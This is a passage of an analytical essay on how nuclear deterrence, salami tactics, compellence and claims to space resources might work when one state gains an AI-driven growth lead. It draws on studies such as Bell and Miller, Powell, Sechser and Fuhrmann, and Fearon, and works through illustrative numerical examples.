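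*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) disputed this, using different methods and accounting for each pair's earlier conflicts. Previous work had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller found no significant difference in either wars or low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

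Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 help explain why the results are so fragile. They score each pair's conflict from 0 for no dispute to 7 for the most violent cases.

| Pairs of countries | Number of pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan, since both had them | 1 | 3.54 |

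Nuclear pairs look much more violent than other pairs, but most of the others, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, and some of those are allies. India and Pakistan alone account for at least a quarter of the conflict among nuclear pairs. The result therefore depends heavily on a few rivalries, even though the data include thousands of cases.

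Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid this problem with a method called synthetic control. They studied three rivalries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and the United States and North Korea. For each rivalry, they combined data from other pairs of countries into an imitation that matched its record before both countries had nuclear weapons, then compared the two from that point on. Only one of the three fitted the general claim that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict, and support remained limited after they allowed for each side's power and determination.

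These tests give little reason to expect small wars whenever two countries have secure nuclear arsenals. They are also weak evidence that a country with an AI-driven growth lead would hold back, because its lead would change the conventional military balance much faster than anything in the data.

### Kargil and the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan are the usual example of the paradox, but they don't fit Snyder's version well, because Pakistan, the weaker country, started the 1999 war. Less than a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, India found that Pakistani soldiers posing as militants had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India retook many of the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure. More than 1,000 people died, but India never sent its army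 across the line.

Scholars disagree about why India held back. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing reason that the fighting did not become a full-scale war. India's army chief at the time said that political leaders held back because they wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly found that explanation too weak when the public was angry and an election was coming. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle the matter.

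It is also unclear whether nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that they did not, even in the Kargil war. It disputes work by Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, who found that the weapons led Pakistan to pursue its existing aims more vigorously for a time, without achieving them.

India has since used more force. It sent soldiers on raids across the line in 2016 and bombed a site inside Pakistan proper in 2019. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Both sides then attacked with drones, missiles and artillery, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

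India's economy is about ten times the size of Pakistan's, so these crises give some idea of what conflict under a growth lead might look like. They suggest that a richer state can gradually take steps against a nuclear rival that once seemed too dangerous. They also show limits, since India took no territory and stopped after four days. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) argues that India, as the larger and more successful country, has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear. Pakistan might see nuclear weapons as a way to reverse a defeat that threatened its existence, which tempts its leaders to exploit the danger of nuclear war. Sood thinks nuclear deterrence can help contain such fighting, but that misjudgement, passion or faulty technology could still escalate it.

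### More force, more risk

Powell's 2015 model explains how the weaker side could attack. In the model, using more force improves the chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger chooses how much force to use, and the defender then decides whether to give way or to resist and add to that risk.

The next table simplifies this by assuming that the defender always resists. The leader still gains 10 from winning and loses 100 in a nuclear war. The probabilities are invented.

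| Force the leader uses | Chance of winning a limited war | Risk of nuclear war | Average value | Value if the nuclear risk triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 1% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 70% | 3% | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| Full | 90% | 10% | −1.9 | −23.7 |

The leader does best with a medium force. If every risk triples, it does best with a small one, even though it could send far more. Powell found that this kind of instability makes very violent conflict less likely but lower-level conflict more likely. In his account of Kargil, the danger of nuclear war deterred India from using its full strength, which let Pakistan start a small war that it would otherwise have avoided. A lagging state might likewise start a small conflict with a leader if nuclear danger deters the leader from using its full strength.

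On this account, small wars become possible when nuclear war seems too likely, rather than when it seems impossible, as is usually argued. The two explanations also have different policy implications. Kapur (2005) observes in *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that if a secure nuclear balance causes the violence in South Asia, reducing the chance of nuclear war could lead to more low-level conflict. If it doesn't, governments can reduce that chance without causing more of this conflict.

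A growth lead would also change the chances of winning in the second column. Suppose better drones and sensors raise a small force's chance of winning from 40 to 90 percent, a medium force's to 97 percent and a full force's to 99 percent, while the nuclear risks stay the same. The small operation would then be worth 7.9, the medium one 6.4 and the full one −1.1. The leader gains most from being able to win small operations, and the full operation is still not worth launching.

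*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* challenges Powell's assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. If accidents become likelier as a war drags on, overwhelming force may reduce the danger by ending the war sooner. In that model, the chance that a war turns nuclear is

np(1 − p) / (a + np(1 − p))

where p is one side's chance of winning, n is the rate of nuclear accidents and a sets how fast wars end. If n is 0.4 and a is 1, an even war has a 9 percent chance of turning nuclear. When one side has a 98 percent chance of winning, the figure is below 1 percent.

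The paper cites the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 as an example. About 30,000 Soviet troops encircled Budapest and defeated the revolutionaries within eight days, before outsiders could get involved. This is weak support, since no Western army ever joined the fighting. The model also leaves out issues that threaten a state's existence, and the possibility that a very large opening attack is more likely to provoke a nuclear response. Its argument therefore applies better to an outlying island than to a province next to the capital, where the same overwhelming force might look like the start of an invasion.

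### What the leader could do with its lead

*Threading the Needle* gives two conditions for coercing a nuclear rival with conventional forces. The challenger must be able to win while limiting where it fights, what it attacks, how much force it uses and how long it takes. It also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the loser is deterred from responding with nuclear weapons. The loser must then either concede or escalate to a worse conflict. According to the article, such opportunities are likely to be rare, because the limits that reduce the risk of nuclear escalation also make the war harder to win. A growth lead could make them common. For example, a leader with thousands of spare drones could win at sea without attacking its rival's mainland bases.

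Autonomous weapons might also let the leading state get around a tripwire force, a small garrison that deters an attack because killing its soldiers would put pressure on their government to retaliate. Drones could surround the island, block its supplies and wait, without killing anyone. The lagging state could shoot some down, but the leader would replace them.

A blockade likewise leaves the lagging state to decide whether to fire first. The United States used a naval quarantine this way during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and backed it with the threat of air strikes and an invasion. A rich country could keep up a blockade for years, but a long one allows more time for accidents and for anger to build. It could also become as threatening as an invasion if the lagging state imports much of its food or fuel.

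Cyberattacks are harder to punish because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that covert attacks, including sabotage and assassination, weaken deterrence that relies on retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the leading country could use many deniable, automated attacks to slow its rival's industry and military research, and so widen its lead. One factory fire could be an accident, but hundreds would probably convince the victim that it was under attack, even without proof in any single case.

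Export controls involve no force, so a threat to answer them with nuclear weapons is the hardest to believe. They can still make the leader's other options more effective, since a country without advanced chips will struggle to build drones or defend its networks.

### A disputed province, one demand at a time

A leader could also divide a large demand into smaller ones, which strategists call salami tactics. Suppose the lagging state holds an island province that the leader claims. The lagging state rates losing the province at −60 and nuclear war at −100. The whole province is worth 10 to the leader. The leader makes five demands over several years, each worth 2.

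As before, the lagging state's critical risk is the highest chance of nuclear war that it would accept to avoid giving way. The third column shows this risk when each demand is considered alone. The fourth shows it when the lagging state also sees a 10 percent chance that giving way will eventually lead to the loss of the rest of the province.

| Demand | Loss to the lagging state | Critical risk, this demand alone | Critical risk if it fears more demands |
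|---|---|---|---|
| Let the leader's drones patrol nearby waters | 3 | 3% | 8.7% |
| Let the leader inspect ships going to the island | 5 | 5% | 10.2% |
| Withdraw missiles and troops | 10 | 10% | 14.2% |
| Accept a local government that the leader chooses | 17 | 17% | 19.5% |
| Hand over the province | 25 | 25% | 25% |

Suppose the mildest nuclear warning available to the lagging state, such as sending armed missiles out of their garrisons, carries a 6 percent chance of nuclear war. If the lagging state considers each demand alone, it accepts the patrols and inspections. Its threat becomes credible when the leading state tells it to withdraw its missiles and troops, because it would rather run the 6 percent risk than comply. The leading state has only 2 to gain, so it should accept a risk of no more than about 2 percent and therefore back down.

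The leader could respond by making smaller demands. Twelve demands, each for something the lagging state values at 5, would add up to the whole province, but none would be worth resisting at a 6 percent risk. This works because the lagging state has no milder warning. If it could move a single launcher at a 1 percent risk, it could resist all twelve, because the leader would gain less than 1 from each and so shouldn't accept even that risk. A state facing small demands therefore needs ways to raise the danger slightly, as well as conventional forces that can resist.

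The lagging state can also resist earlier by treating the demands as a series. If it sees a 10 percent chance that the leader will eventually take the rest, then even the patrols are worth a 6 percent risk. The leader therefore has reason to present every demand as its last, leave long gaps between demands, or switch to another dispute for a while.

The lagging state only has to deter the patrols if it acts before they begin, but once the drones have been there for a year, it has to compel the leading state to remove them. By then, the leading state may see itself as defending the status quo. A public warning is likely to be most believable before a visible step such as withdrawing the troops. Withdrawal would also leave the province unable to resist the next demand.

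### Why nobody knows where the threshold is

The leader would not know its rival's values precisely. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* describes Schelling's view that the nuclear brink is more like a curved slope, where a person can stand with some risk of slipping, than a cliff edge. The article adds that the slope is covered in fog.

The nuclear threshold is uncertain partly because it depends on individual leaders. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that a ruler might tolerate great harm, or react violently to a minor provocation that touched on personal honour or domestic politics. McDermott and her co-author similarly emphasise how much leaders differ in their tolerance of risk, emotional self-control and resilience. A change of ruler could therefore shift the threshold suddenly, even if the country's arsenal stayed the same.

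Governments also keep their thresholds vague so that rivals can't safely approach them. Two Italian physicists reported in 2002 that the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear forces had described four dangers that might lead to their use: the loss of much of the country's territory, the destruction of much of its army or air force, economic strangulation and internal destabilisation. He did not say how severe each would have to be. By his account, a blockade or a campaign of subversion could cross the threshold without any fighting.

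A rival's past restraint is a poor guide to how close the nuclear threshold is. Suppose the leading country knows that one of its twelve small demands will provoke a nuclear response, and each is equally likely to do so. The first demand has an 8 percent chance of provoking it. If the first six pass safely, the seventh has a 17 percent chance. If the country took those six successes as proof of the rival's weakness, it would grow more confident as the danger doubled. The successes could be evidence of weakness if the country had been unsure whether any of the demands would provoke a response.

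*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that very capable AI might predict or manipulate a rival's decisions well enough to avoid this danger, but that manipulation probably wouldn't work on rulers whose own trustworthy AI advisers could point out the deception. That protection would be weaker in a state that had to rely on foreign AI.

### Hitting nuclear forces by accident

A leader may intend to fight only for the island and still damage the weapons that its rival relies on for survival. Suppose the lagging state has 24 attack submarines and six missile submarines. The leader protects its ships with underwater drones that can't tell the two types apart, and the drones sink 20 of the 30 submarines. On average, they will sink four of the six missile submarines, which is two thirds of the rival's deterrent at sea. The rival can't be sure that this was unintentional.

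Forces on land have the same problem. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an attack on launchers that threaten ships might also destroy nuclear weapons. Some states also use the same command networks for conventional and nuclear forces. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* warns that the longer a conventional war lasts, the more likely one side is to attack the other's communications, which would weaken the other's ability to retaliate. A state that feared losing this ability might act drastically to save it. Under its published doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked sites that its nuclear response depends on.

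In May 2025 India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, a base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India may have chosen Nur Khan for its transport and refuelling aircraft, but Pakistani commanders had to judge the purpose of the attack while it was going on.

A growth lead could make such mistakes either rarer or more common. *Threading the Needle* advises American planners to prepare in peacetime for operations that stay within geographic limits or avoid striking weapons with both conventional and nuclear uses. A very rich leading country could more easily leave those targets alone, because it would have other ways to win. But its sensors would be tracking many more of its rival's submarines and launchers, which could look to the rival like preparation for a disarming strike. If automated forces chose thousands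 of targets an hour, officers would have little time to notice that some were nuclear.

Wars can also widen as each side looks for an advantage elsewhere. AUSA's *Risking Nuclear Escalation* studied the Kargil war and the Sino-Soviet fighting of 1969. It predicts that military leaders will encourage escalation, and concludes that spreading a conflict to new areas is significantly more destabilising than using more force in the same place. Two small wars are thin evidence, but this conclusion suggests that a leading state fighting over an island would be safer sending more drones there than opening a second front near its rival's missile bases. The lagging state might make fighting on the island riskier by moving nuclear-capable launchers there, so that the leading state could not attack the island's defences without risking a strike on nuclear weapons.

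## What deterrence protects: existing territory versus new resources

A leading state that takes a disputed island, even in small steps, takes something its rival already holds. It could instead expand into places that belong to nobody, such as the asteroids, the deep seabed and orbits around the Sun. The lagging state would keep all its land and factories, so there would be no attack for its nuclear weapons to deter.

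### Why possession makes a threat believable

A threat to defend the homeland is easier to believe than a threat to defend a place abroad, as Schelling suggested by comparing Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches with Britain's decision to go to war over Poland. One reason is that giving up part of a homeland makes a threat to defend the rest less believable. Schelling wrote that if the United States let the Soviet Union take California, it could not persuade Moscow that it would fight for Oregon. By contrast, a state that lets a rival mine an empty asteroid reveals very little about whether it would defend its capital.

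Threats over territory and new resources also differ in who has to move first. A state defending its territory can station troops on the border and wait, which leaves the enemy to decide whether to start a war. A state trying to stop a rival from mining asteroids would have to set a deadline, say how much mining it would tolerate, and then act if the rival ignored it. Any limit would look arbitrary, because there is no obvious place to draw the line between a rival's first mining probe and its hundredth.

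The formula for critical risk captures little of the difference between keeping territory and gaining new resources. Suppose the lagging state rates nuclear war at −100, the loss of a province at −20 and the gain of some asteroids at 20. Under the formula, it should accept up to a 20 percent risk of war to keep the province (20/100) and up to a 17 percent risk to get the asteroids (20/120).

The gap widens if governments are loss-averse, meaning they mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. Suppose all losses, including nuclear war, count double. The acceptable risk stays at 20 percent for the province, because both numbers in the fraction double, but falls to 9 percent (20/220) for the asteroids.

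There is some evidence that governments behave this way. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 disputes under Section 301, an American law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. American policymakers were more determined when trying to avoid losses than when seeking gains. Trade disputes are very different from nuclear crises, however. *Prospect theory, rational choice, and international relations* adds that psychologists developed and tested the idea on individuals, not groups, and that keeping the status quo in foreign policy is rarely risk-free.

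Loss aversion also depends on what a government thinks it already has. If a country's share of world output fell from 40 percent to 1 percent, its rulers might see that as a loss even if its economy never shrank. They might then take far greater risks over the asteroids than the calculation suggests.

### Claiming the Sun's energy

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson describes unclaimed resources as a second way for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected the rest might raise its output about a billionfold without entering anyone else's territory, if it did not run out of raw materials first.

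The argument matters even if the leader claims a share of the solar system's resources no larger than its share of world output. Suppose better technology has given it 90 percent of that output. This lead will be temporary, because the leader will eventually approach the limits of what technology can do and other countries will catch up by copying it. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, its rivals will have only a tenth even after their technology is equally good. *How to make the future better* makes the same argument and adds that a single company might do this too.

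The lead would be permanent only if other countries kept respecting the leader's claims. Collectors wear out, and a rival with equally good technology might move into the gaps they leave. Space may also add less than Davidson's argument suggests. In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson guessed that Earth had enough room for growth for a leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space.

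### Keeping everything and shrinking anyway

In the next table, a lagging state keeps everything it has and its output stays at 40, while the leader's output grows from 60 to 6,000.

| Leader's output | Lagging state's output | Lagging state's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 240 | 40 | 14% |
| 600 | 40 | 6% |
| 6,000 | 40 | 0.7% |

The lagging state's people may live as well as before, but their country has gone from producing nearly as much as the leader to producing less than 1% of total output.

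About two thirds of the fall in the lagging state's share happens while the leader's output grows from 60 to 240. At that stage the leader might only be building factories at home, which is hard to present as aggression. By the time the leader's expansion into space was obvious, the lagging state would have little of its share left.

The lagging state might also consider the share of new resources it could have had. Suppose the solar system could support 100,000 units of output, a thousand times what the two countries produced at the start. If the leader took everything, the lagging state would miss out on the 40,000 units it would have received from a division in proportion to original output. Even with that much at stake, a government could reasonably care more about keeping its first 40 units than about gaining the next 40,000, because people usually value extra wealth less as they get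 richer, and they have to be alive to enjoy it.

### Would 60 percent of output bring 60 percent of the resources?

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the new resources or nearly all of them. If countries invested in proportion to their output and started at the same time, it would get about 60 percent. Its rivals would also have good reason to resist a larger claim, because a country with nearly all the new resources could dominate the others.

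The case for a larger share depends on machines that build more of themselves. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors power mines on asteroids, and the mines supply the material for more collectors. This growth starts slowly. In a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which the essay draws on, 99 percent of the mining happens in the last 4 of 31 years.

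A small head start can therefore become a large lead. In the essay's example, the first country has about five times as much energy as the second after about 36 years, or 83 percent of their combined total. Catching up also gets expensive quickly. After four years, the first country's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area, so if it had initially invested $500 million, a rival starting then would need $40 billion to match it.

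The next table applies this to the 60 percent question. Investment is split 60 to 40, the leader's machines double a number of times before the rival starts, and then both grow at the same rate until nothing is left to claim.

| Leader's head start | Leader's share of the new resources |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 1 doubling | 75% |
| 3 doublings | 92% |
| 6 doublings | 99% |

The essay's figures imply a doubling about every seven or eight months at first, so a head start of six doublings would take just under four years. One commenter objected that no rival with the necessary technology would wait even a year, since that would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. If so, the head start would only be as long as the gap in technology. Pimpale estimates that China currently lags by seven months in AI, and a gap of that length would give the leader about 75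 percent.

Access to space is more unequal than output, though. According to a November 2026 podcast summary in Forethought's *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The summary also lists advantages of arriving first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from earlier attempts, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

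A rival could make up for some of this by concentrating its efforts. If the United States used 1 percent of its launch capacity for self-building machines and China used all of its own, they would start roughly level. The essay similarly says that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by investing heavily in space. That would work only while the leader paid little attention, because the leader could respond by using more of its own rockets.

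Arriving first might not secure a country's access to sunlight either, because another country could build collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's, as long as its equipment could withstand the heat. That would favour the country with the best design, which would probably be the leader.

If countries simply competed, the leader would therefore probably get well over 60 percent, and nearly all of it if its rivals started several years late. But these estimates are for an industry that doesn't exist, and another commenter compared the gap between today's space projects and a self-building mine to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory.

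### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and asteroids, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*). It also gives every state the right to use space and free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

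Lawyers disagree about whether a company that can't own an asteroid can own the metal it digs out. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract, while stating that the United States claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, although its State Council, which reviews draft laws, had concluded that the Outer Space Treaty didn't settle the question. Badreddine (2025) describes considerable controversy over developed states' claim that commercial mining is legal. The dispute covers what the treaty's words meant in 1967, how governments have interpreted them since, and whether later practice has changed their meaning.

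The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, support the American interpretation. They declare that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they provide for safety zones around sites on the Moon, where countries are supposed to coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. Seventy countries have now signed, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, but China and Russia have not. New Space Economy (2026) describes the accords as political commitments rather than a treaty, and calls resources and safety zones their hardest legal issue. A country with safety zones around all the best ice deposits could keep others out in practice without claiming to own them.

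The law is even less clear about sunlight. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says it is currently legal to seize power by building a Dyson swarm, which is probably too confident. A few solar collectors would count as ordinary use of space, but a swarm that left no room for anyone else's would be hard to reconcile with every state's right to use space, and might count as appropriation by occupation.

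The law of the seabed does more to protect countries that arrive late. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. The convention's basic scheme requires an applicant to identify two mining sites of equal estimated value, and the authority reserves one of them for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. A similar rule for asteroids would guarantee the lagging state something to mine once it had the technology.

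But the United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. A country that leads in space could likewise stay out of any new agreement, or leave the Outer Space Treaty, which allows any party to withdraw on a year's notice.

Law is therefore unlikely to stop a determined leader, but it could affect deterrence. If countries agreed on who could use which asteroids, the lagging state would have a recognised holding to defend, and both sides would know when someone had violated it. Such an agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone had a large lead. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends work on governing deep space and suggests making new international institutions temporary at first. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite network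 that the United States and other countries set up under interim agreements and made permanent nine years later.

The terms would still be hard to agree on. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which pre-AGI wealth turns into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Countries that are poor today could make the same objection to dividing resources according to current output.

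### How deterrence might reach into space

A lagging state could interfere with the leader's expansion without using nuclear weapons. Forethought lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites among the ways rivals might respond to American dominance in space.

Schelling thought that firing at Soviet weapons in orbit might have serious consequences, but not the same ones as firing at missiles on Soviet soil. A lagging state could therefore damage the leader's solar collectors or mining ships in space with less risk of nuclear war than if it attacked the leader's territory. However, a leader with a vast economy could replace the equipment.

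Launch sites are fewer and harder to replace, but the main American ones are in Florida, California and Texas. A strike on them would be an attack on the American homeland, where the threat of American nuclear retaliation is most believable. The strike would also have to come early, because once machines in space could build more machines from asteroids, destroying the launch sites would do little to slow the expansion. The lagging state would therefore have to risk nuclear retaliation while the project still looked like ordinary mining.

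The leader might also hold its rival back without appearing to attack. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped supplying the French army until the troops left. A leader with nearly all the world's launch capacity could similarly refuse to launch a rival's cargo. This would work well against a country without its own rockets, but not against China or Russia.

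To exclude those countries, the leader would have to stop their launches by force. A missile shield's orbital interceptors could also destroy rockets carrying satellites, so the leader could prevent its rival from replacing the satellites that warn of an attack and help carry launch orders. A dispute about asteroids would then threaten the survival of the rival's deterrent.

A nuclear threat over space resources could be much more believable if the lagging state also fears losing its deterrent. Suppose it rates the loss of some asteroids at −5 and nuclear war at −100. It should then accept up to a 5 percent risk of war over the asteroids alone. If it also sees a 30 percent chance that the leader's control of space will destroy its deterrent, and rates that outcome at −80, its expected loss rises from 5 to 29, and it should accept up to a 29 percent risk of war.

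The leader's intentions might be harmless. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher interviewed on the podcast, expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but hold back from using it. Davidson suggests a leader might credibly commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty while it collected resources. It could back this promise by leaving launch routes open and letting inspectors check what it put in orbit. But the lagging state would have to believe the leader would still keep its promise once it had thousands of times as much energy, some of which could power weapons.

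The lagging state could also try to occupy part of the growth frontier first, so that deterrence might protect it like existing territory. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland. They could not easily have left under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and probably drawn in the United States. A crewed base beside a mining site on the Moon might work similarly, because the leader could not seize the site without endangering the crew.

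Distance would weaken the deterrent effect. Schelling expected the Soviet Union to struggle to convince others that an attack on Cuba would be like an attack on its own territory, and a base on the Moon would be even harder to treat as part of the homeland. The base would also protect only the ground around it, so the leading country could mine somewhere else.

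## Using nuclear threats to stop a rival's growth or claim a share of it

A lagging state that can't secure its own part of the growth frontier might threaten nuclear war unless the leader hands over some of its new wealth or stops growing. Either threat would be compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence because the other side has to change what it is doing.

### Demanding a share

Suppose the lagging state demands a payment that it values at 10 and that costs the leader 10, and both rate nuclear war at −100. The critical-risk formula implies that the lagging state should accept up to a 9 percent risk of war to get the payment (10/110), and that the leader should accept up to 10 percent to avoid paying (10/100). The lagging state therefore loses the advantage it had when its regime's survival was at stake. In that case, it would run an 80 percent risk and the leader only 9 percent.

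Larger demands make its position worse.

| Value of the payment to each side | Lagging state's critical risk | Leader's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 33% | 50% |

If both governments also weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the lagging state's critical risk for a payment of 10 drops to 5 percent, while the leader's stays at 10 percent.

A very large growth lead, by contrast, gives the leader more reason to pay. If the leader produces fifty times as much as its rival, 1 percent of its output equals half of the rival's output. If the lagging state values that payment at 30 and the leader values it at only 2, their critical risks are 23 percent and 2 percent, so the leader should pay.

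But a state that has extracted one payment can demand another, and other nuclear powers would notice that the method works. If the leader expected to make fifteen such payments in all, giving way would cost it 30, and its critical risk would rise to 30 percent.

The threat would also be hard to believe, because a regime that stays poor still has a country, and a nuclear war would probably destroy that country.

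### What past nuclear threats achieved

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help states force concessions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. About 20 percent of threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with about 32 percent of threats by other states. After accounting for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made threats more effective. They argue that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for taking what a state wants, and that the harm to the attacker from using them would far outweigh the gain from most demands.

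Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found a much larger effect. He examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and counted each opposing pair twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals in 14 of 26 cases, and states with the smaller one in 4 of 26. Kroenig argues that the state with more warheads can accept more risk because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. *Winning with the Bomb*, by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009), also found that nuclear weapons helped states prevail in crises, but the advantage was over opponents that had none.

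| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Threats meant to change the status quo | 20% success with nuclear weapons, 32% without |
| Kroenig | Which side achieved its goals in a crisis between nuclear states | 54% for the larger arsenal, 15% for the smaller |
| Beardsley and Asal | Which side prevailed in a crisis | Nuclear states do better against non-nuclear ones |

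Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count as success. If the Soviet Union demands that Western troops leave West Berlin and they stay, the West has won the crisis, but only by keeping what it had. The data used by Kroenig and by Beardsley and Asal can include such victories, so they mix deterrence with compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only attempts to force a change, which are closer to a lagging state's demand for a share of the leader's growth.

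Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, so judging a few crises differently could change his result considerably. Sechser and Fuhrmann can't observe cases in which a government gave way before anyone threatened it. If nuclear powers often get their way this way, the explicit threats in their data are the ones that were always likely to fail.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is perhaps the best candidate for successful nuclear compellence, since the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. But the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and it made concessions in return. It promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

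None of the three studies, even the more favourable ones, suggests that a poor nuclear state could reliably force a rich one to pay. Kroenig found an advantage for the state with the larger arsenal, which a much richer leader could easily afford. The advantage that Beardsley and Asal found doesn't apply here, because the leader also has nuclear weapons.

### North Korea's aid bargains

North Korea is the obvious counterexample, because it has repeatedly obtained aid in negotiations over its nuclear programme. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme, and in return the United States promised it 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build it two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the consortium never finished the reactors.

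North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Four months later, it agreed to shut down and then disable its main reactor site in exchange for up to a million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid. It received much of this before the talks collapsed. In 2012 the United States offered 240,000 tons of food aid for a pause in nuclear and missile tests, but cancelled the offer when North Korea launched a rocket weeks later. At a 2019 summit in Hanoi, Kim Jong Un offered to close the reactor site if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. President Trump refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

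North Korea received its most generous offer in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test. By 2019 it had tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb and missiles that could reach American cities, but it got no deal. If nuclear threats had brought in the money, the payments should have grown with the arsenal.

North Korea also offered to stop building weapons in exchange for payment. That offer is easier to believe than a threat to fire them unless someone pays. A country that accepts such a deal becomes safer and has a reason to pay only while the other side complies. A state that has already built its arsenal has less to offer unless it is willing to dismantle some of it.

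The sums were also small. The United States gave North Korea a little over $1.3 billion in aid between 1995 and 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was about a thousandth of 1 percent of American output a year. More than half of the aid was food, much of it in response to famine. South Korea and China gave more, partly because they feared what would happen if North Korea collapsed.

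A lagging state might do better with the same method if it could offer something the leader badly wanted and couldn't get elsewhere. It could offer to keep people in control of its launches, give up a weapon like Poseidon, or accept limits on its missiles that would make the leader's missile defense cheaper. But a state that sold too much of its deterrent could do nothing if the payments stopped.

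### Why a rising state can't simply promise restraint

The lagging state could try to stop the growth before it becomes dangerous, instead of asking for a share. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon explained that a country that is becoming stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it may lead the country's rival to prefer to fight now.

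Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and the lagging state now gets 40 of that 100. If it attacks in the first year, it can keep its 40 a year, or 400 in total, but it would lose 150 in the war, which leaves 250. If it waits, the leader will be so strong from the second year on that the lagging state gets only 10 a year, or 90 over the remaining nine years. Even if the leader gave it all 100 in the first year, waiting would bring only 190, so the lagging state does better by attacking.

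Both states would prefer a deal that gave the lagging state 30 a year to war. The lagging state would receive 300 in total, and the leader would keep 700, compared with 450 if the war cost the leader 150 too. But in the second year the leader could cut the payment to 10, and the lagging state would have no better option than to accept.

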